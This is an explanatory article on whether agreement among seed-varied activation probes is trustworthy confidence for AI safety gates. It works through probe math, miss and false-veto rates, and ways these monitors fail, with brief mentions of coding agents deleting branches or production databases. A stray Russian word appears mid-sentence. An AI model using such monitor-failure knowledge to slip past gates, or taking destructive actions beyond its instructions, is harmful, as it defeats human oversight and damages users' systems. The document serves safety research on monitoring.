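# Whether agreement among probes trained from different random seeds is trustworthy confidence for AI safety gating

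## What is a probe ensemble, and what must a safety gate decide?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a large language model as input and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for some property of the text or action the model is handling. In AI safety, probes are typically used to detect danger, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or an agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools on someone's behalf) being about to do damage. Developers sometimes train several copies of a probe that differ only in their random seed, and treat agreement among the copies as a reason to trust the result. Whether that inference is sound matters most when the score alone determines whether an action goes ahead.

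### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to train probes that pick out conversations in which a bad answer could do real harm.

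Training a probe is ordinary supervised learning. The developer collects texts with known labels, runs each one through the language model, saves the activations, and fits a classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The optimizer adjusts the probe's parameters to lower the cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply when the probe puts high probability on the wrong label. The language model's weights stay fixed.

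Since texts differ in length, the probe also needs a way to pool many token activations into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared the three common designs, among others, on cyberattack prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest is the linear probe. It has one weight vector w, as long as the activation, and gives each token the score w·x. It averages these over the n tokens, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

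score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe replaces w·x with a small neural network, in which matrix multiplications alternate with a step that sets negative numbers to zero. The network can respond to combinations of features that no single direction in activation space captures.

An attention-pooled probe learns how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. It has a query vector q and a value vector v. Token j, with activation vector xⱼ, gets a weight of exp(q·xⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q·xᵢ) over all tokens i. The probe outputs the weighted average of the token scores v·xⱼ. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a shared MLP, then add up several such averages, each with its own q and v. Learned weights can in principle concentrate on one harmful sentence in a long document, which a plain average would dilute.

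All three designs need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations while answering, which leaves only the probe's own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with comparable accuracy. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a linear probe at the front of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The complete system used a fortieth of the computation of a baseline in which a large classifier examined every exchange.

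### What the seed controls, and how to measure disagreement

Before training starts, software fills a neural probe's parameters with random numbers. The random seed is the integer that determines those numbers. If training uses small batches, the seed usually also fixes the order of the examples. A seed ensemble is a set of probes that share the same training data, architecture and underlying language model and differ only in random initialization.

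The idea comes from work on full-sized neural networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks from different starting points, averaged their predicted probabilities, and recommended five members as a default. The average tended to be less certain on inputs unlike the training data. The usual objection to the method is that training several networks takes a lot of computation. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, each training run took about 29 hours, and the ensemble had only three members. This objection mostly doesn't apply to probes, because every member can reuse the same stored activations.

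Developers already train probes on many seeds, mostly for purposes other than measuring agreement. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture 100 times and kept the copy with the lowest validation loss. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for locating uncertain passages in generated text, retrained its probe on five seeds and found that the standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.017. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one.) AUROC describes average performance over a test set, so two probes can have identical AUROC and still rank a particular input quite differently. A gate that relies on agreement therefore has to compute it for each input.

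Suppose an ensemble has m members and that they give one input the scores p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. The mean score is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

and the standard deviation across members is

s = √( ((p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (pₘ − p̄)²) / m ).

A cruder measure is the vote split. Each member votes safe or unsafe according to a threshold, and the developer counts the minority. A more elaborate one is mutual information, which rests on entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy in bits is

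H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The mutual-information measure takes the entropy of the mean prediction and subtracts the mean entropy of the members:

I = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(pₘ)) / m.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compute this quantity over seeds to estimate the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more training data could reduce.

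The subtraction is needed because some uncertainty has another source. Suppose a probe's input shows only that an agent will run a clean-up script, and half of all such scripts delete something important. The best possible score is 0.5, and more examples of the same sort would not improve it. This randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty. If five probes all output 0.5, the mean and each member have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, because the probes all agree that the two outcomes are equally likely. Low disagreement therefore doesn't justify acting unless the mean score is also close to 0 or 1.

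Mutual information measures conflict between ensemble members, which is narrower than ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it does not peak where knowledge is scarcest. It is about 0.28 bits when the members' scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a standard picture of complete ignorance, but reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members output 0 and half output 1.

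### The gate and its two errors

A gate is a rule that turns a score into one of three decisions: approve, veto, or escalate to a more expensive reviewer, which may be a larger model or a person. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade of this kind with two thresholds. A prompt that scores at or below the lower threshold passes, one that scores at or above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and anything in between goes to a prompted language model. By sending 8% of prompts to the language model, the cascade reached a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. Cunningham and colleagues use escalation differently. Their first stage sends flagged exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so it can flag more freely.

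The natural rule for a seed ensemble uses the mean and spread of the probes' scores. When the spread is small, the gate approves if the mean is low and vetoes if it is high. It escalates everything else.

Such a gate can approve an unsafe case or veto a safe one. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases it approves, and the false-veto rate is the share of safe cases it vetoes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for the gate in its coding agent, Claude Code, where the classifier is a language model and not a probe. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real sessions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first has flagged, cut the false-veto rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which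 got through, whereas the false-veto rate comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Dangerous examples are scarce in real traffic, so the miss rate is harder to estimate.

The errors also differ in their consequences. A false veto in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, as the agent looks for another route, while a miss may let the agent delete a production database. The strictness of each threshold should depend on those consequences.

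Escalating to a human does not necessarily improve safety, because a tired человек may approve a dangerous command. Claude Code falls back to asking the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands.

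A probe's AUROC doesn't determine any of these rates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an operator deploys a score together with a threshold, and that a probe can rank cases well overall and still be useless at the only threshold the operator can accept. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.9 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when they limited false alarms to 1%.

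### Calibration and distribution shift

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so about 3 in 100 of the actions that score 0.03 should be unsafe. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that a network can be accurate without being calibrated, and vice versa. Probes are often poorly calibrated. In a plain-language account of their project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes relative to the labels, so they chose which cases to escalate by distance from the median score rather than from 0.5.

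A miscalibrated probe can give an extreme score that is wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asks how best to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to puncture a tire. The probe put the probability of high stakes close to zero, so a rule that escalates only uncertain scores did not escalate the conversation.

Developers can correct miscalibration with labelled data if the data resemble the inputs the probe will receive in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and it can be severe. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones that hid a harmful request among whole repositories of harmless code. The averaged linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Attention pooling barely helped, missing 10% and 88%. A variant,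 which takes attention-weighted averages within a sliding ten-token window and keeps the highest one, missed 9% and 3%. Retraining the linear probe with a new seed would not have changed the averaging that caused it to miss long attacks.

### Five probes and one action

Suppose a coding agent is asked to clean up old branches in a shared repository and proposes deleting a batch of them. Five probes, trained identically except for their random seeds, score the danger at 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03.

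The five scores sum to 0.17, so their mean is 0.034. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.00052. Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.000104, so the standard deviation is about 0.010. All five probes vote the same way at any threshold above 0.05. The entropy of the mean score is 0.214 bits and the mean entropy of the individual probes is 0.212 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.002 bits out of a possible 1.

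All five probes give low scores, and they agree by every measure. A developer would be tempted to approve because five separate training runs led to the same answer, which feels like independent confirmation. Escalating a case that looks settled would also take time and money.

The documentation for lmprobe, a Python library that trains probes and combines them into ensembles, encourages this reading. One of the library's functions returns the standard deviation of the members' scores on each input. The *Probe Ensembles* guide labels a value below 0.05 "High confidence — members agree", treats a value from 0.05 to 0.15 as moderate uncertainty, and suggests considering manual review for anything higher. The five probes fall well inside the high-confidence band, as would five probes that all output 0.5. The guide also warns that the thresholds are approximate, vary with the task, and need calibrating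 on the user's own data.

That guide also uses a bootstrap ensemble rather than a seed ensemble. According to lmprobe's *Ensemble* reference page, each member trains on a different resample of the training set, and the random seed only makes the resampling repeatable. A bootstrap resample draws as many examples as the original set holds, with replacement, so it repeats some and on average contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrap disagreement therefore reflects how much the verdict depends on which examples were in the training data, while seed disagreement reflects how much it depends on where the optimizer started, with the data held constant. Bootstrapping makes sense for the library's default probe, which lmprobe's *Classifiers* page lists as regularized logistic regression, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend resampling for learners whose training has little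 randomness of its own. But a cut-off of 0.05 for bootstrap members does not automatically apply to members that differ only by seed.

Even with perfect calibration, a score of 0.034 means that 34 of every 1,000 such approvals would be unsafe, which is a lot for an action nobody can undo. The spread is small partly because all the scores are near the bottom of the scale, but the highest is still two and a half times the lowest, and the standard deviation is almost a third of the mean.

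Those objections concern how to read the scores, but a more basic one concerns the agreement itself. The five probes learned from the same labelled examples and receive the same activations. The action in question, deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, is one that Anthropic's incident log records as a real mistake by an agent. The five matching scores show that changing the seed made little difference to the output. What, if anything, does that show about whether the action is safe?

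## What does a different random seed change in a probe?

Matching scores from five probes trained with different seeds are evidence only if the seeds could have produced different probes. That depends on the shape of the loss that training minimizes, and for the simplest probes the seed has no lasting effect.

### Logistic regression with a penalty

The averaged linear probe is a logistic regression. Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activation, so a single vector xᵢ can stand for each training text. Let yᵢ be +1 for an unsafe text and −1 for a safe one. Developers usually add an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of the weight vector. Leaving out the constant b, the loss is

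L(w) = log(1 + exp(−y₁ w·x₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−yₙ w·xₙ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each logarithmic term is convex, which means that its value halfway between two weight vectors is at most the average of its values at the two ends. For the penalty, the value halfway between u and v lies below the average by exactly (λ/8)‖u − v‖². Adding everything up gives

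L((u + v)/2) ≤ (L(u) + L(v))/2 − (λ/8)‖u − v‖².

The loss is strictly convex, so it has one minimum. If two different vectors both had the lowest possible loss, their midpoint would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. A suitable optimizer that runs to completion therefore reaches the same minimum from any starting point.

So fully trained seeds agree whatever the data. If a developer replaced all the labels with coin flips and retrained the five probes, they would still agree perfectly. They would also agree on activations unlike any in the training set. The training set contains no information about directions perpendicular to all its activations, but the probes match exactly in those directions too, because any part of w there adds to the penalty without changing the logarithmic terms, and so is zero at the minimum.

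Any spread that remains comes from unfinished optimization. The distance from w to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient at w divided by λ. If two members stop when the gradient is shorter than ε, their logits (the scores before the sigmoid) on an input x differ by at most 2ε‖x‖/λ. Longer training makes this bound as small as the developer likes.

Some software doesn't use the seed at all by default. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python implementation, uses the seed in only three of its six solvers (sag, saga and liblinear), to shuffle the data. The default solver, lbfgs, doesn't use it, so fitting with five seeds returns the same probe five times. Repeated fits sometimes differ slightly, in which case the documentation recommends a smaller tolerance.

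The scores in the branch-deletion example ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Fully trained logistic regressions with a penalty could not have produced that range, so those probes must be of another kind, or their training stopped early.

### Separable data without a penalty

Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum if the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every unsafe text a positive logit and every safe text a negative one. Doubling such a w always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Separability is common with activations because they have thousands of dimensions. If there are no more training texts than dimensions, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels, so any labelling is separable.

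Only the direction of w affects which side of the boundary an input falls on, and the direction does settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent, with a small enough step size and any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the direction whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The reason is that each example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its logit moves away from zero on the correct side. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary contribute, and the starting weights become negligible beside a vector that keeps growing.

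The probe's direction converges very slowly. After t training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Cutting that error to a tenth of its value at a thousand steps would take about 10³⁰ steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with a fixed step size, the logistic loss has the best convergence rate in a broad family of losses. Soudry and colleagues report that normalizing the gradient speeds up convergence considerably.

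Developers stop far earlier than that. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 activation probes for at most 100 passes through the data, stopping when validation loss had not improved for ten passes. On the larger of the two datasets, the limit was about 3,400 updates. Soudry and colleagues also proved that if the maximum-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss must eventually rise, even while accuracy improves. Stopping based on validation loss therefore tends to end training well before the direction has converged.

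When training stops early, the probe's weights w still partly reflect their random initialization w₀. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training activations to w, so training changes w only within the span of those activations (the set of all their weighted sums). The component of w₀ orthogonal to that span never changes. On an ordinary input, the part of the weights that grows during training eventually outweighs this component. But if an input x is orthogonal to the span, its logit is still w₀·x even after a million steps, and whether the probe classifies it as safe or unsafe depends only on the seed.

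All this assumes plain gradient descent. Many probes, including Khatri's, are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the update separately, which can take the weights outside the span. Soudry and colleagues give an example in which Adam does not reach the maximum-margin direction. They also cite later work on AdaGrad, a related method whose limit can depend on the starting point.

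### How large the leftover noise is

With squared error instead of the logistic loss, the effect of initialization can be calculated exactly. Young (2026) derived it in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* for a linear predictor that has more dimensions than training examples and can fit all the targets exactly. The random seed determines the starting weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the initialization scale. Training then follows the gradient of the squared error continuously until the fit is perfect.

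The gradient is again a weighted sum of training activations, so the part of w₀ outside their span survives untouched. Inside the span, if the activation vectors are linearly independent, exactly one vector fits all the targets. Call it w_data. It is the same for every seed, and the trained weights are

w = (the part of w₀ outside the span) + w_data.

Now take a new input x and split it the same way, writing x⊥ for its component outside the span. The prediction is

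x·w = x⊥·w₀ + x·w_data.

The second term is identical in all members. The first is a sum of independent normal variables, each multiplied by one coordinate of x⊥, so its variance is α² times the sum of the squared coordinates:

variance across seeds = α²‖x⊥‖².

The variance in this formula depends on the geometry of the training inputs and on a setting that most developers leave at its default. The formula includes neither the labels nor any measure of whether the prediction is right.

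Young checked the formula by training ensembles of 256 members with gradient descent on 20 examples in 60 dimensions. Across initialization scales spanning a factor of about 300, the observed variance differed from the prediction by a median of 1.9% in relative terms. Sampling noise alone would produce a similar error, since the variance of 256 normal draws has a standard error of about 9%, and averaging the experiment's ten repeats would reduce the typical error to about 2%.

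Suppose the training set has two examples, (1, 0, 0) with target 1 for unsafe and (0, 1, 0) with target 0 for safe. Every trained probe has a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 0. The third weight keeps the starting value set by the seed, because no training example has a nonzero third coordinate. For the query (1, 1, 2), the component outside the span of the training examples is (0, 0, 2), which has length 2. Each probe therefore predicts 1 plus twice its third starting weight.

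| Initialization scale α | Mean prediction | Standard deviation across seeds | Share of seeds voting safe at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | practically none |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | about 40% |

The data and the query are the same in both rows. A gate that accepts any ensemble with a spread below 0.05 would act on the first row and escalate the second. If the probes all started from zero weights, as they do in some implementations, the spread would be zero for every query.

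At a fixed scale, the ensemble's spread ranks inputs by their distance from the span of the training data, which is a reasonable signal of unfamiliarity. The query (1, 1, 0) has no spread, and (1, 1, 4) has twice as much as (1, 1, 2). But a developer can compute this distance, ‖x⊥‖, directly from the training activations without training any probes. It also misses many unfamiliar inputs. For example, the query (1000, 1000, 0) is a thousand times larger than anything in the training set and still has no spread. Once the training activations span the whole space, which takes at least as many examples as dimensions, x⊥ is zero for every input and fully trained members all agree.

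Early stopping makes that last boundary less sharp. In a direction where the training activations vary only slightly, the gradient is weak and the starting weights fade slowly, so the members still differ there when training stops. The spread then also reflects directions that the training data barely cover, and its size there depends on the stopping time as well as on α.

The same scaling could undo the agreement about deleting branches. The five scores correspond to logits of −3.48, −3.18, −3.89, −2.94 and −3.48, which average −3.39. Suppose the average is the part all five linear probes share, and their differences come entirely from starting weights outside the span. With the same random draws at ten times the scale, and no new information about the action, each logit would lie ten times as far from the average. The scores would be about 0.01, 0.22, 0.0002, 0.75 and 0.01, so one of the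 five would count as a vote to block the action.

### When a random prior repairs this

An initialization scale can be meaningful if it expresses a belief about the weights. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is a probability distribution over the weights before seeing data, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data. If the prior for each weight is normal with standard deviation τ, the posterior variance at the query in Young's setting is τ²‖x⊥‖². The seed ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this, so it is correct when α happens to equal τ. If someone expects the third weight in the example to be around 1 in size, the correct standard deviation at the query is 2, and 0.02 is a hundred times too small.

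Randomized priors are designed to make disagreement among ensemble members reflect a chosen prior where there is no training data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an ensemble in which each member combines its own frozen random function with a network trained so that the sum of the two fits the data. The network learns to cancel the frozen function where there are training examples but doesn't have to elsewhere, so the members keep differing there.

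Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior when the model is linear and the noise in the targets is normal with a known variance. Each member also has to train on targets with fresh noise of that variance added, and the L2 penalty has to match the noise and the prior. For nonlinear networks the samples are no longer exact, though in their reinforcement-learning experiments the method did much better than ensembles without priors.

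A classifier can use a related method called anchoring, which Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. An ordinary L2 penalty pulls every member's weights towards zero. Anchoring gives member k its own random target aₖ, drawn from the prior, and replaces ‖w‖² in the penalty with ‖w − aₖ‖². For logistic regression, each member's loss is still strictly convex and has one minimum, but the minima now differ because the anchors do. Changing only the optimizer's starting point would still leave each member's minimum the same.

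Pearce and colleagues proved that, under a normal approximation, the anchored spread is exactly right for weights that the training data do not constrain, such as the third weight in the example. The spread is generally too small for weights that the data partly constrain. For example, if the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the true variance to 0.5, the anchored ensemble has a variance of 0.25. Agreement among anchored probes therefore still suggests somewhat more certainty than the data support.

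The repair also requires a defensible prior scale. This is hard to choose for a probe, since few people have views about how strongly an arbitrary direction in a language model's activations should predict danger. Rescaling the activations also changes the answer, unless the prior changes with them. However, the repair makes the assumption explicit, so the developer can test it on labelled data.

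### Probes with hidden layers

MLP and attention-pooled probes have nonconvex losses, so the argument for a single minimum fails and different seeds can produce different weights. But probes with different weights can still behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a probe's weight vector but not its outputs. The relevant comparison between seeds is therefore of the probes' predictions, not their weights.

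The best-known evidence that different seeds produce different predictions is in *Deep Ensembles*, where Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from several random initializations. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, networks from different initializations had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on the labels of many test images. Successive snapshots from a single training run were much more alike.

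Fort and colleagues divided the share of labels on which networks differed by the error rate, because inaccurate networks have more room to disagree. By that measure, fresh initializations gave more variety at a given accuracy than four ways of perturbing one trained network. The gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks, including one trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images. If seeds lead to different functions that all fit the training data, their agreement on an input carries some information, because the data could have supported other answers and none of these training runs produced them.

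Even complete networks sometimes converge to very similar functions when trained independently, as *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports for networks for graph-structured data.

Fort and colleagues' networks learned their features from raw pixels, so different seeds could lead to different internal features. Probes trained on the same activations have a more specific reason to agree, since they can differ only in how they combine the features those activations already contain.

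Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, describe this problem in classifiers of satellite images. They attach five small classification heads, each with its own initialization, to one frozen network. They argue that shared features, labels and loss can lead the heads to similar decisions even when their weights differ. Heads trained to differ on blurred images were consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images, which indirectly supports the argument. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) makes a similar point about networks with many outputs on a shared base, and adds a frozen random prior to keep the outputs diverse.

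A table in *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct sign of this. One of the paper's image-classification baselines is an ensemble of 16 final layers on a single frozen network. The researchers ran each method five times with new random initializations, and the final-layer ensemble was the only one whose variation between runs rounded to zero on all five measures of accuracy and calibration. This is the expected result if the final layer is linear and its training loss is convex, although averaging 16 members also hides some differences between them.

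Giving the members more freedom does not guarantee variety either. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into a frozen model, from 15 seeds to predict brain scans. The adapters had perpendicular weights, like Fort and colleagues' networks, but computed nearly the same function. The seed-specific part of each prediction had a correlation of −0.003 with brain activity, so it was noise. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) notes that even retraining all the weights of a pretrained language model with several seeds tends to give only marginal gains from averaging, because the weights stay close to where they began.

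Hidden-layer probes can still differ when they share activations. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a hidden unit's first-layer weights is a linear combination of training activations, just as in a linear probe. The part of those weights outside the span of the training activations therefore keeps its initial value unless a penalty shrinks it. An MLP probe's response to an unfamiliar input can depend partly on this leftover initialization noise, and the size of the noise is as arbitrary as in a linear probe.

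Measurements on language-model probes are few and hard to interpret. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds on each of seven models. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from zero for a Llama model (0.625 for all three seeds) to 0.064 for a Gemma model (0.604, 0.479 and 0.625). All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items. If the test set has 48 items, two of the Gemma probes gave different predictions on at least seven of them. The Llama probes could also disagree on individual items despite their identical accuracies, just as probes with identical AUROCs can.

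When Khatri kept the probe fixed and changed only the language model's batch size or numerical precision, two to nine times as many verdicts flipped as the change in accuracy implied. Khatri also retrained all the probes with the original seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly, but did not try a second seed.

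## Why can every member agree and still be wrong?

Probes trained from different seeds can differ greatly and still make the same mistake. A short calculation shows which errors disagreement can reveal.

### Splitting the error

Let η be the true probability that a particular action is unsafe, p the score from a probe with a randomly chosen seed, and μ the average score over all possible seeds. The probe's error is

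p − η = (p − μ) + (μ − η).

The first bracket changes with the seed and the second is the same for every seed. Squaring both sides and averaging over seeds removes the cross term, because p − μ averages to zero. That leaves

average of (p − η)² = variance of p across seeds + (μ − η)².

The last term is the shared error. An ensemble's standard deviation estimates only the variance term. No statistic computed from the scores alone can estimate the shared error, because the scores don't contain η. Adding members doesn't help, since it only brings their mean closer to μ.

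In the branch-deletion example, the five scores had a mean of 0.034 and a variance of 0.000104. If the deletion is unsafe, η is 1 and the average squared error is 0.933. The variance makes up about 0.01% of that, and the rest is error that all five members share. If η is instead 0.034, the shared error is zero. The scores are the same in both cases, so their small spread doesn't show whether the ensemble is almost perfect or badly wrong.

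### Learning a word in place of an intention

Suppose every unsafe prompt in a training set contains the word "explosive" and no safe prompt does. Suppose also that each activation has two coordinates. The first is 3 if the word is present and −3 if absent, and the second is 1 if the user intends harm and −1 otherwise. Every training activation is then either (3, 1) or (−3, −1).

A logistic regression with an L2 penalty, trained on equal numbers of each, puts its weights along (3, 1), the only direction the training activations span. If the weights are (1.5, 0.5), the training examples get logits of 5 and −5, or scores of 0.993 and 0.007, so the probe looks excellent.

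A harmful request that avoids the word has the activation (−3, 1). Its logit is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 and its score is 0.018, from every seed. A harmless question about the history of explosives has the activation (3, −1) and scores 0.982, also from every seed. The activations contain the user's intention, but nothing in the training data favoured it over the word, which had the larger coordinate. A few labelled examples with the word but no harmful intent, or the reverse, would correct this, whereas more seeds would not.

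Real safety probes make errors of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two collections they had not seen.

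To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent prompts to remove the phrasing of an attack, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

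Wang and colleagues mainly used support vector machines, whose training problem is also convex, so new seeds would have reproduced essentially the same mistakes.

A probe can also learn a relationship that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict when a language model's answers are unreliable. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. One simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B's final layer scored 0.54 on short answers when its training and test data matched, but −0.14 when it had trained only on other kinds of task. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still performed well, so the activations had kept the information, but its relationship to correctness had changed. Changing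 the seed cannot make a probe learn a relationship that its training set doesn't contain.

### Young's two regions

In the examples so far, the members agree on something false. Young constructs a case in which they agree on the best available prediction, but the amount of disagreement is still a misleading measure of what is unknown.

An input X is either 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin J lands on 0 or 1. Labels at X = 0 are fair coin flips independent of J, while the label at X = 1 equals J. The probe must predict the label at X = 1, but all its training data come from X = 0. Those data contain no information about J, so the uncertainty about that label stays at one bit however many examples are added. This uncertainty is all epistemic, since anyone who knew J would know the label, and a single label from X = 1 would remove it.

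A noisier version is more realistic. The label at X = 1 is now 1 with probability 0.1 if J = 0, and with probability 0.9 if J = 1. The best prediction for someone who doesn't know J is the average, 0.5. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty faithfully would have half its members predict 0.1 and half 0.9. Their mutual information would be the entropy of 0.5 minus the entropy of 0.1, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. (Nats are the units that result from natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

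Training does not produce that ensemble. Cross-entropy loss rewards hedging with a prediction of 0.5, so every well-trained member predicts 0.5 and the mutual information goes to zero. Varying the seed changes the optimizer's starting point, which does not capture the uncertainty about J.

Young's Theorem 5 states this in general. It has three assumptions:

- The members can represent the best prediction, and it is the only one that minimizes the expected loss on the queries.
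- With enough training, members from almost all seeds come arbitrarily close to it.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the members' predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

All members approach the same prediction, so by continuity their disagreement approaches zero. Because the disagreement measure is bounded, its average also approaches zero. The true uncertainty depends only on the problem, so training does not change it.

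Young tested this on the noisy version with ensembles of eight small neural networks. The estimated uncertainty fell more than 600-fold, from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value remained 0.368. The early estimate was closer only by accident, since it reflected how the networks had been initialized.

The third assumption holds for the standard deviation and mutual information but not for the vote split, which jumps when a score crosses the threshold. Members that score 0.499 and 0.501 vote differently at a threshold of 0.5, so an ensemble's votes could be evenly split even when its standard deviation and mutual information are close to zero.

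The first assumption fits an ordinary probe worst. In Young's experiment, each batch contained 256 new tasks, each with its own value of J and a label drawn at X = 1. The networks therefore saw the query region many times and learned that it was evenly balanced. A probe trained once on a fixed dataset has no labels from regions the dataset omits, so its loss doesn't single out any prediction there. Young considers this case closer to the paper's other result, where the spread is leftover initialization noise. Penalized logistic regressions also agree completely, but their shared score on an unfamiliar input need not be a sensible average.

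A probe can approach Young's conditions if its training data come from many settings that differ in some way the activations don't record. Suppose half the companies in the data keep backups, and deleting a branch is dangerous only at the companies that don't. With enough data, all the probes will score such deletions near 0.5. At a company without backups, all the scores will be too low because the activations don't record whether a backup exists.

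### Agreement near the middle and agreement near zero

A gate that checks the mean as well as the spread would still escalate when every member of Young's ensemble outputs 0.5. The probes that learned the word "explosive" are more dangerous, because they all give a harmful request a score of 0.018 and the gate approves it.

A hedged score can also be low. If 97% of companies keep backups, well-trained probes will agree on 0.03, and a gate may approve the deletion at a company that has none. Standard checks would miss this error because 3% of such deletions across all companies really are dangerous, and Young points out that a predictor of this sort passes every test of calibration. To find it, the developer would need to know which company the agent was working for.

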